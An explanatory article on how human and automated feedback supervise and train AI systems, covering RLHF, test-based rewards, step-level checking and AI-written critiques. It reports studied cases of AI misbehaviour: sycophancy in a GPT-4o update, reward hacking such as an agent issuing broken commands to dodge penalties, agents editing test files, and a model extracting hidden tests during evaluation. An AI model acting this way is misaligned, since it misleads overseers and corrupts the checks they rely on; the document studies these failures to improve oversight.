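# Feedback signals for supervising AI systems that may optimise for approval

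## How reviewers' judgements inform people and train AI systems

People who supervise an AI system learn about its mistakes from feedback signals, which are recorded judgements or measurements of its work that a person or a training process can act on. Examples include an engineer's decision to accept or reject a piece of code, a paid annotator's rating, a failed automatic test and a thumbs-down in a chat window. In ordinary software, a bug report changes nothing until a programmer reads it. Developers of large language models, which write text and code one small chunk (a "token") at a time, also use feedback signals for training, so the judgement of one output alters later outputs.

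When an experienced engineer reviews a coding assistant's proposed change to a program and rejects it, her verdict informs several people. She knows not to use the change. After a month of such verdicts, her manager sees that the assistant is poor at database code. The assistant's developer compares the accept rates of two versions before deciding which to release. These uses don't alter the assistant itself, but the developer can also turn the verdict into a number and give it to a training algorithm. The algorithm adjusts the model to make similar changes less likely, even if nobody understands what was wrong with this one.

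A favourable verdict counts as approval whether or not the work deserved it. False approval is approval of work that is wrong. Detecting it requires ground truth, which is the best available answer to whether the change is correct, reached independently of that verdict.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how users' responses train a commercial product. The code editor Cursor predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The feature handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company converts the responses into reward, the number that reinforcement learning tries to increase. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion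 is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. A model that maximises this reward therefore shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. During training, the model's behaviour varies at random, and the algorithm makes behaviour that is rewarded more likely and behaviour that is penalised less likely. The company then releases the new version to users, and the next round of data takes another hour and a half to two hours to collect.

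The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher accept rate. The training therefore worked as intended, but this is weaker evidence that the suggestions themselves improved, because withholding doubtful suggestions is enough to raise the accept rate, and the reward encourages the model to do so. Verdicts are less informative as a measurement once developers have trained on them.

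*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI first tried the new version on a small number of users, as it usually does, with these ratings among its measures. The users seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI had made several changes at once and does not blame the ratings alone, but it thinks they probably amplified this behaviour.

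### From comparisons to a trained model

Cursor can train on raw verdicts because its users supply them in such numbers. An engineer who reads whole changes cannot keep pace with a training run. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this by training a second model to predict her judgements. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) set out the procedure for summaries of Reddit posts, and it transfers to the coding assistant almost unchanged:

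1. The developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions and samples several candidate changes for each of many requests.
2. A reviewer sees two candidates for the same request and picks the better one.
3. The developer fits a reward model, which takes a request and a change and returns a single number, r. In the usual version the probability that reviewers prefer change A to change B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean a coin toss, a lead of 1 point means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 points about 88%. Fitting consists of adjusting the reward model until these probabilities match the choices that reviewers made.
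4. The assistant writes new changes, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring changes more likely. No reviewer needs to look at any of them.

The last step comes with a brake. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives the total reward as

r_total = r_PM − λ · D_KL(policy ‖ policy₀)

where r_PM is the reward model's score, "policy" is the model in training and policy₀ is the model as it stood at the start. The D_KL term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the two have come apart. To estimate it, the developer takes outputs from the model in training and averages the difference between the log-probability that this model gives them and the log-probability that the starting model gives them. The result is zero if the models are identical, and large if the trained model favours outputs that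 the starting model would hardly ever have produced. The constant λ sets the price of drift.

Developers include the penalty because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of output and can be badly wrong about others. It penalises drift towards working code just as much as drift towards code that merely looks tidy. A small λ means strong optimisation pressure, or a hard push towards high-scoring outputs. Developers can also apply pressure without further training, by generating N candidate changes and delivering only the one with the highest score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat the two methods as closely related, with N controlling the pressure in the second.

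Much of the information behind the engineer's judgements is lost when they are used to train a model. She may have rejected one change because it corrupted a file and another because she disliked the variable names, but the comparison data record both the same way. The reward model is fitted to whatever features her choices have in common, which may not be her reasons. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the score usually applies to an entire output, so the algorithm gets no information about which line earned it.

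### Tests in place of a reward model

RLHF is now only one of the methods developers use to train a model after its initial training on text. Lambert lists it beside training on worked examples and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check gives the score. For the coding assistant, the developer runs the program's tests on each proposed change and scores it 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. Whatever assigns the score is called the grader, which is a test suite here and a reward model in RLHF.

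Test suites are appealing because a model can't pass them by flattering a reviewer. The Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it used fixed rules wherever a question allowed them, because they resist manipulation, and kept a learned reward model for tasks like creative writing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a model that reasons at length before answering, reports that the company used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training.

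That confidence made more sense for the tasks DeepSeek had in mind, where the model submits a boxed answer or a contest program and has no access to the grading. A coding agent, by contrast, works among the project's files. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on training such agents, reports that before its developers added safeguards, the agents edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases and read the project's version history, which may contain the finished fix, in 4.6% to 20.5%.

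Tests can also give wrong results without tampering. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns real software projects into training tasks. It takes a fix that a project has already adopted, separates it from the accompanying tests, and restores the project to its broken state. It keeps the tests if they fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. This shows that the tests can tell those two versions apart, but not that they can judge a third version written by the model. The team found tests that checked behaviour unrelated to the written task, and tests that expected a typo from the original fix. A correct change can fail such tests, and a wrong one can pass tests that cover too little. Training then penalises the correct change or rewards the wrong one.

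A reviewer's mood doesn't affect a test suite, but the score is still a proxy for what the person wanted. *The Verification Horizon* describes unit tests as fairly robust and needing few resources, but able to capture only a small part of that. Expert review captures more and is hard to fool, but there is never enough of it.

### Quality, opinion and score

Saying that an assistant "does well" can mean that any of three things went up. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give each its own symbol and, in a programming experiment, measure each separately.

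| Quantity | For the coding assistant | In the experiment by Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How good the work is | Whether the change fixes the fault and breaks nothing else | Whether the program passes all of the problem's tests, 34 on average |
| How good the reviewer thinks it is | The engineer's verdict | The verdict of a student with ten minutes, who may write and run tests |
| The score the grader gives | The reward model's number, or a pass or fail | Whether the program passes the two simplest tests |

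The researchers chose the two-test grader after seeing that students mostly checked programs by writing two or three easy tests. The grader imitated the students' verdicts well, correlating with them at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one student's verdicts and another's. The students' verdicts correlated with actual correctness at 0.49. When the researchers trained a model on the two-test score, students approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often than the untrained version's, but the share of correct programs barely changed.

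The model was small (7 billion parameters), the ten reviewers were students working under time pressure, and "correct" meant passing a longer list of tests. An engineer with a whole afternoon would presumably do better, so the 14.3 points should not be taken as typical. The experiment does show that the gap can appear under ordinary training, with a grader that nobody had designed to be exploited.

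The central problem with training on approval is that the algorithm responds only to the score. Quality affects training only to the extent that reviewers recognise it and the grader has learned their judgement. Lambert writes that as training goes on, the score usually keeps rising, while real quality rises for a while, then levels off and falls. He thinks no version of RLHF can fully escape this, because a learned reward is always an approximation. He also distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Here the model does get better at earning the score, even on new requests, and the problem is what the score measures.

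A reward model's score can diverge from quality for two reasons, which need different remedies. Sometimes the reward model is wrong about what reviewers would prefer. Lambert mentions models that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model scores them highly, a result any engineer would reject at a glance. One way to catch this is to split the comparison data in half, fit a reward model to each half, train against one and check whether scores on the other also improve. Lambert shows a 2022 experiment of this kind in which gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second after roughly 150,000 training samples. In other cases the reward model matches the reviewers' judgements, but the reviewers are mistaken. A second reward model doesn't help then, because it learned from the same mistaken reviewers. Wen and colleagues consider this case more harmful, because people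 can reject bad work only if they notice that it is bad.

### Sycophancy and reward hacking

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a person at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. If an engineer writes that a fault must be in the cache when it is actually in the database query, a sycophantic assistant rewrites the cache. Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, and they exclude errors the model would have made without a hint from the user. Other researchers also use the word for excessive praise or emotional validation, and the GPT-4o update was sycophantic in that wider sense. When reviewers prefer agreement, training on their judgements can strengthen sycophancy, and Shapira and colleagues derive mathematically the conditions under which this happens.

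Reward hacking is earning a high score through behaviour the designers did not want. *The Verification Horizon* treats it as a special case of the false positive, in which work passes without solving the task because the agent exploited a leak or a loophole. That definition covers an agent that edits its tests, but it is a little too narrow. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training Cursor's coding agent, Composer, on users' responses, with a new version as often as every five hours. At first the company discarded any example containing an invalid tool command, and Composer began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it escape the penalty. Composer had avoided being judged without anyone approving bad work, and the company fixed the problem by counting broken commands as failures. Later Composer began asking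 clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise code it had not written. The company changed the reward again after seeing the rate of editing drop.

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick with the broken commands. It may have, but their post offers no evidence of reasoning, and reasoning isn't needed to explain what happened. If broken commands on hard tasks are penalised less often than honest attempts, reinforcement will make them more common. A model can move a long way towards pleasing outputs without representing the people or programs that judge it.

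In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it has beliefs about its grader and acts on them. In their account, this degree varies with the setting, so the same model might seek reward on coding tasks but not in casual chat. In one of their examples, which they say they hand-picked, a model added irrelevant text processing to its program because a hidden grading file in its workspace checked for it.

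Two coding assistants might attach long, reassuring comments to their changes for different reasons. One formed the habit because engineers accepted such changes more often. The other has inferred that its reviewer skims the code and reads the comments. Their output may be identical for months, but if both learn that the reviewer now runs the code and ignores the comments, only the second has a reason to change. Højmark and colleagues use this difference to measure reward-seeking, which they found increased during a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. Penalising long comments should weaken a habit, but it may teach a reward-seeking assistant only that somebody now checks the comments.

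## What checks on results and on steps reveal about errors

An engineer's approval is evidence that a change is right, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often she also approves changes that are wrong. Suppose that 10% of a coding assistant's changes are wrong, and that reviewers approve 95% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 changes, 900 are right and reviewers approve 855 of those. The other 100 are wrong and reviewers approve 40. The approval rate is 89.5%, and 40 of the 895 approved changes, or 4.5%, are wrong. Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer in one line:

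P(wrong | approved) = P(approved | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(approved) = 0.40 × 0.10 / 0.895 ≈ 0.045

The bar means "given that". Approval has cut the chance of an error from 10% to 4.5%, so the review is worth having.

Now suppose training on these verdicts teaches the assistant to add comments that reassure a hurried reader. Reviewers then start to approve 70% of the wrong changes but judge the right ones as before.

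| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes per 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong changes that reviewers approve | 40 | 70 |
| Approval rate | 89.5% | 92.5% |
| Share of approved changes that are wrong | 4.5% | 7.6% |
| Share of rejected changes that are wrong | 57% | 40% |

The quality of the assistant's work has not changed, but approval has risen by three percentage points and more bad changes get through. A manager who sees only the approval rate is worse off than one who sees nothing. If she assumes that her reviewers are as careful as ever, she will infer from the 92.5% rate that only about 4.5% of all changes are wrong, when the true figure is still 10%. If the assistant improved its comments until reviewers approved 95% of wrong changes, the same share as correct ones, the overall approval rate would reach 95% and an approval would carry no information about whether a change was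 correct.

These numbers are invented, but a team can estimate its own by randomly sampling approved and rejected changes and determining whether each is correct. Without the rejected changes, it can't tell how much good work reviewers turn away. The samples also have to be fairly large. Among 200 approved changes, about 9 would be wrong in the "before" column and 15 in the "after" column, and chance can easily produce a difference of that size.

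### Finding the cause of an error

Even a correct rejection doesn't show the developer what to fix. Suppose an engineer reports a slow page and blames the cache, but the fault is in a database query. The assistant rewrites the cache. It may be unable to diagnose such faults, or it may never have seen the query log that would have revealed this one. It may have read the engineer's remark about the cache as an instruction. Or it may have learned to go along with the user's diagnosis because engineers approved changes that did so. Each of these causes would lead to the same bad change and the same rejection, so to tell them apart the developer has to vary the task and watch what happens.

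| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | Rerun the task many times, with full information and clear wording | Hardly any run succeeds |
| Missing information | Add the query log | Many more runs succeed |
| Misread instruction | Reword the request without adding any facts | Many more runs succeed |
| Learned habit that scores well | Remove the user's stated opinion | The assistant stops blaming the cache |

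The reruns matter for every row because a language model's output varies at random, so one success after a change of wording may be luck. They also reduce the risk of concluding too soon that the assistant lacks an ability. An assistant that solves a task one time in twenty will probably fail on a single attempt, but it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts.

Removing the user's opinion shows whether the error is sycophancy as Shapira and colleagues define it. But engineers are often right about their own software, so removing their opinion can also remove useful information. It helps to try a different wrong opinion as well. If the assistant blames the cache when the user does, and the network when the user does, it is following the user.

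### Checking answers and checking steps

All of these experiments rely on someone being able to tell whether a run succeeded. An outcome check scores only the final result, as when a test suite gives a change 1 or 0. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such checks as needing few resources but unable to show which step caused a failure. A process check scores each step, and the total reward is the sum of those scores.

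Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using a 70-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and also the trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems where the written reasoning contains at least one wrong step. To label the steps, annotators read each solution and marked the first major mistake.

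Models that learned only from whether their answers were right got 23.5% of problems wrong, about the same as the 22.3% for models that imitated worked human solutions. The gap in reasoning errors was larger. When the researchers rewarded final answers directly, starting from a model that had not studied worked solutions, the lowest trace error was 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for their best-known process-based model, which was trained on worked solutions and step judgements. The size of this gap is uncertain because the annotators disagreed a good deal about what counted as a mistake. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if a step counted as wrong only when both annotators said so, and 22.8% if one was enough.

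The next year, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found that step labels had a clear advantage even when judged by final answers. The OpenAI team used models built on GPT-4 and harder, competition-style problems. Human labellers marked individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first wrong one. The training set contained about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To make better use of the labellers' time, the researchers mostly showed them solutions with wrong answers that the current reward model rated highly.

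The resulting reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.30, the score falls to 0.25, so one doubtful step can give an otherwise strong solution a low score. The researchers generated many solutions to each of 500 test problems and used the reward model to pick one. The chosen solution had the right final answer 78.2% of the time. On newer exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the step-trained reward model reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers.

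Those two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, which makes them hard to compare. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of label varied, using their large reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels again gave better results. The researchers think the earlier study found no such advantage because it used too few step labels. Their own results fit this explanation, since a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of answer labels.

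One explanation for the advantage of step labels is that they show where a wrong solution fails. An answer label shows only that there is a mistake somewhere. If a solution is correct throughout, both kinds of label carry the same information. On hard problems nearly every attempt contains a mistake, so another "wrong" label on an answer teaches the reward model very little.

The experiment shows that step labels produce a better judge for choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the solution-writing model against that judge, so the 78.2% is little evidence of how reliable the judge would be under stronger optimisation pressure.

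It is also less clear than it was in 2023 that models need step labels to learn about steps. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, "up to polynomial factors" in the number of steps. The result assumes that the training data cover enough of the situations that matter. They conclude that any gap between the two in practice probably comes from the algorithms. But a polynomial factor can still mean a lot of extra data, which developers have to pay for.

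Uesato and colleagues had already found similar evidence. Their reward models learned only from labels on final answers, yet the models' scores agreed better with annotators' step labels than with the answer labels. Training against one of these reward models reduced trace error to 5.5%. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the effect into a method. A checking model reasons about a solution and is rewarded only for correctly predicting whether the answer is right. This also improves its ability to judge the steps, provided that the steps determine the answer and that the model cannot predict the answer without thinking them through. A wrong step usually ruins the answer in school arithmetic but often doesn't in software, where a change can be wrong in a way that no available test exercises.

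### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A model can reach a correct answer by a lucky guess or by two errors that cancel out. A coding assistant can stop a program from crashing by suppressing the error message, and the program will pass a test that only checks for crashes. In both cases, an outcome check gives full marks, and training strengthens whatever the model did to get them.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, measured how often strong models reach correct final answers through flawed proofs. Thirteen judges, all former competitors at or near International Mathematical Olympiad level, graded more than 5,000 AI-written proofs. For one set of problems, the researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers and checked whether the proofs were also valid. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy when a valid proof was also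 required, and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. Models with similar final-answer accuracy can therefore differ widely in how often their reasoning is valid.

Even here the ground truth is imperfect. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², which gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. But their errors are probably not independent, since both are likely to miss a subtle gap, and in that case the true error rate is higher.

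Small models seem to do considerably worse. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 pieces of reasoning from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found flaws behind 50% to 69% of their correct answers, depending on the model. These percentages depend on the paper's own reasoning score and cutoff, so they aren't comparable with the judges' verdicts on o3. Results were worst on questions that require combining several facts.

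Checking a model's reasoning can also improve its answers. *PRIME* (2026) describes training runs in which a model earned its reward only if a larger model judged both its reasoning and its answer valid. Average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 41.7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 43.2% to 47.1% for one with 14 billion. According to the paper, this is because rewarding answers alone also rewards lucky guesses. Process checks can help without training, too. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a model compared several possible actions at each step of an agent's work and picked the best. With nine candidates per step instead of one, the agent's success rate rose from 48.7% to 55.7% on one benchmark and from 49.8% to 54.3% on another.

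### Process checks make mistakes too

People can check an arithmetic answer by comparing it with the correct number. Checking a step takes judgement, so developers usually train a second model to do it. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that the model being supervised can exploit the checker's quirks during training.

The checker can also give the right score for the wrong reasons. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek, while building a model for writing proofs, trained a checker to list the faults in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. The checker's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and an expert's. If the expert had given a proof 0, the checker could therefore earn full reward by also giving it 0 and inventing a fault to justify the score. To prevent this, the researchers trained another model to judge whether the listed faults were real and whether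 they justified the score, and multiplied the checker's reward by the resulting rating.

The average quality of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in predicting scores stayed the same. A developer who tracked only that accuracy would have missed both the problem and the fix. The 0.96 calls for some caution because it came from the same model whose approval the checker had been trained to win. Experts later confirmed the finished system's strong results on competition proofs, which is better evidence that the overall approach worked.

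Process checks that are too lenient may do more harm than ones that are too strict. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared both kinds of step checker and found that models learned to exploit the lenient ones, whereas the strict ones only weakened the training signal. This makes sense because a model can find and repeat a bad step that earns a reward, but wrongly rejecting a good step gives it nothing to exploit. The paper recommends leaning towards strictness when a developer has to choose. This advice is plausible but not firmly established, because the paper only trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on narrow tasks.

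Locating a fault is also harder than noticing it exists. *ARBOR* (2026) presents an automatic method for finding where a long chain of reasoning goes wrong. Four researchers in the field checked 176 of the failures it had flagged and confirmed 110, or 63%. An engineer could use such a tool to decide where to look first, but she would still have to check the failures it flagged.

A deeper limit on checking a model's written reasoning is that, as *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) points out, nobody can verify that the written steps were necessary for the answer. The model might have reached the same answer without them, in which case a labeller who approves every step learns little about what produced the answer. A log of a coding agent's actions is better in this respect. If it shows that the agent opened the test file and changed it, the agent did so, whatever reasons it gave.

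### Passing tests and being fit to use

Mathematics problems have correct answers, but in software, a test suite checks only part of what people want, and it can pass faulty code or reject correct code.

METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI models, tested an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The people who originally did the work had written tests for it, which the agent could not see. The agent passed them 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read 15 of its changes in full and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one failed at the core of the task in a way the tests had missed. The reviewers estimated that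 changes that passed would still need 26 minutes of repair on average, compared with the 1.3 hours or so that people had spent on the original tasks.

Four passing changes is a very small sample, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. METR (2026) addressed both problems in a follow-up in March. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software problems on which models are graded by automatic tests. To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

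If the projects' original decisions count as ground truth, these reviewers approved 68% of good changes, far below the 95% in the example at the start of this section. This may be partly because they could not run the usual automatic checks. They also rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to being ready, so many of the rejections were probably over finishing touches on which maintainers differ.

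The study also doesn't prove that the models couldn't write acceptable changes. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, as a human contributor would, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. Still, a test score of 60% doesn't mean that a team could use 60% of the changes as they stand.

OpenAI looked at the opposite error, where tests reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports an audit of 138 problems from the same benchmark. These were the problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 independent runs. On its own, such a record looks like missing ability. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and an additional team checked every fault they reported. The audit found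 serious flaws in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that a correct solution need not share. One problem asked for a tool to read type information from Python code. Its tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned, so a valid solution that used any other name would fail.
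- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered work that the description had not asked for. One task description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Models often repaired the fault they had read about and then failed.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

In both examples, the model lacked information, and a developer could have found this out by adding the function's name or the other two faults to the task and running it again.

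The 59.4% covers only problems that were hard for o3, so it can't be applied to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, not counting any flaws in the unaudited problems. Even 16% seems high compared with METR's March study, in which maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. Much of the difference may come from what each team counted. OpenAI counted tests that could reject a correct change, whereas METR counted correct changes that the tests had actually rejected, and a change rejected by a badly designed test can still be incorrect. METR's sample is also too small to rule out a much higher rate.

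The audit also found an error that favoured the models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the task did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task text. Recalling a fix, even a good one, doesn't show that a model can fix an unfamiliar fault, which is what people use the benchmark to measure. The research institute Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

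### Scoring a model that cheats

When a model cheats, the result of an outcome check can depend almost entirely on how the cheating is scored. METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

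| How METR scores the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row. Scoring the attempts as failures fairly reflects what the model achieved within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the work. Scoring them as successes gives a stolen answer the same credit as one the model worked out itself. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which explains the very wide interval.

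According to Transformer's news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a figure of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

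Even the lowest figure depends on METR having caught the cheating, since an exploit that nobody noticed would count as a success. Someone has to check the model's steps to tell honest runs from dishonest ones, so this outcome measure relies on a process check. The cause of the cheating is also uncertain. METR thinks its prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often models cheat. Running the same tasks with the rules stated more plainly would help to distinguish a misunderstanding from a habit that training had rewarded.

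### Waiting for the consequences

Tests and reviews take place soon after the work. Other evidence arrives much later, when somebody tries to restore a backup or has to undo a change that had looked fine. This later evidence is harder to influence by seeking approval. A reassuring comment may sway the engineer who reviews a backup script, but it doesn't affect whether the backup works.

The drawback is delay. At Cursor's fastest pace of a new version every five hours, a fault that appears after 60 days is feedback on a model almost 300 versions old. By then the project has usually absorbed many other changes, and the failure may occur only when two of them combine. Lightman and colleagues describe the same difficulty for final answers, where a learner knows that something went wrong and has to work out where. Here, the steps stretch over months and involve several people.

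Serious consequences are also rare, so seeing a pattern takes a lot of work. Suppose 1% of one version's changes cause a failure within six months, and 1.5% of the next version's do. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level, a team would have to follow nearly 8,000 changes from each version.

A broader measure can produce a result sooner, but the result is usually less specific. An earlier METR trial found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools, at a time when leading models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. The developers' hours included repair work that the benchmark left out, and METR thinks the gap between tests and maintainers' judgement makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. But hours alone can't show whether developers spent the time adding missing documentation, fixing faulty code, or waiting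 for the tool.

Consequences also come only from accepted changes, so they give no information about good work that reviewers rejected. They are most useful for checking the reviewers. A team can count the approved changes it later had to undo because they were wrong, and compare that with the 4.5% or 7.6% it thought it was accepting. The count will be a minimum because some faults are never found.

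## Critiques, debates and the system's own reports

The reviewers in the last section's example approved 40% of the wrong changes they saw. Months later, the team can use this figure to decide how far to trust them, but an engineer needs help while she is reviewing the change. Another model can list the faults it finds, two models can argue about whether the change is right, or the assistant can answer questions about what it did. All of these give her more text to read, which can persuade her without informing her. The help is most useful when it leads her to something she can check herself, such as a line of code or a log entry.

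### Critiques

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries, each covering some aspect of a longer passage. Reviewers saw the passage, the summary and up to eight machine-written critiques, with those the model rated most helpful at the top. They could adopt, edit or ignore each critique.

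With this help, reviewers produced about 50% more critiques. They might have noticed more faults, or just accepted whatever the model suggested. To find out, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Reviewers found the recorded flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without, give or take 5 points each. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' critiques valid, compared with 73% for unassisted reviewers. The extra critiques were about as sound as the others, but assisted reviewers still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

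The models could also sometimes tell that a summary was flawed but could not name the flaw, and the researchers saw no clear sign that this gap shrank as models got larger. A critic's failure to find a flaw is therefore weak evidence that the work is sound.

Imitation gives a critic no direct reward for finding a bug. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, added one by training a critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF:

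1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT wrote and describes the bug as if she had caught it in review. She also checks that an existing critic misses it at least once in three attempts.
2. Critics write several critiques of the altered code, and she rates them, knowing where the bug is.
3. The researchers fit a reward model to the ratings and train the critic against it.
4. When the critic is in use, a search generates 28 candidate critiques and picks one. It adds the reward model's score to an adjustable bonus for each passage of code that the critique comments on.

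The planted bug makes the ratings more reliable. Without it, the contractor may have to judge an obscure claim she can't confirm, and a confident tone may sway her. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in the researchers' automatic tests.

Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with errors that a model had made naturally. The model critics also caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. The researchers think the human reviewers caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments.

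The critics also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments deleted many of them. They caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. The bonus in the last step controls the same trade-off, because longer critiques find more real bugs but also contain more false ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training.

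Every program in these tests contained a known bug, so the results don't show how often the critic would object to good code. Suppose it objects to 80% of wrong changes and 20% of right ones, and 10% of changes are wrong, as in the earlier example. Out of 1,000 changes, it would object to 80 wrong ones and 180 right ones, so 69% of its objections would be false alarms. The critic could still be worth using if the engineer can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, but probably not if each one takes an afternoon.

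In a further experiment, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic claimed to have found a problem, a second reviewer agreed 24% of the time that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison is skewed in the critic's favour, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to. About three quarters of its objections also made little difference to the rating. Even so, the critic found hundreds of errors in data that OpenAI had been using for training.

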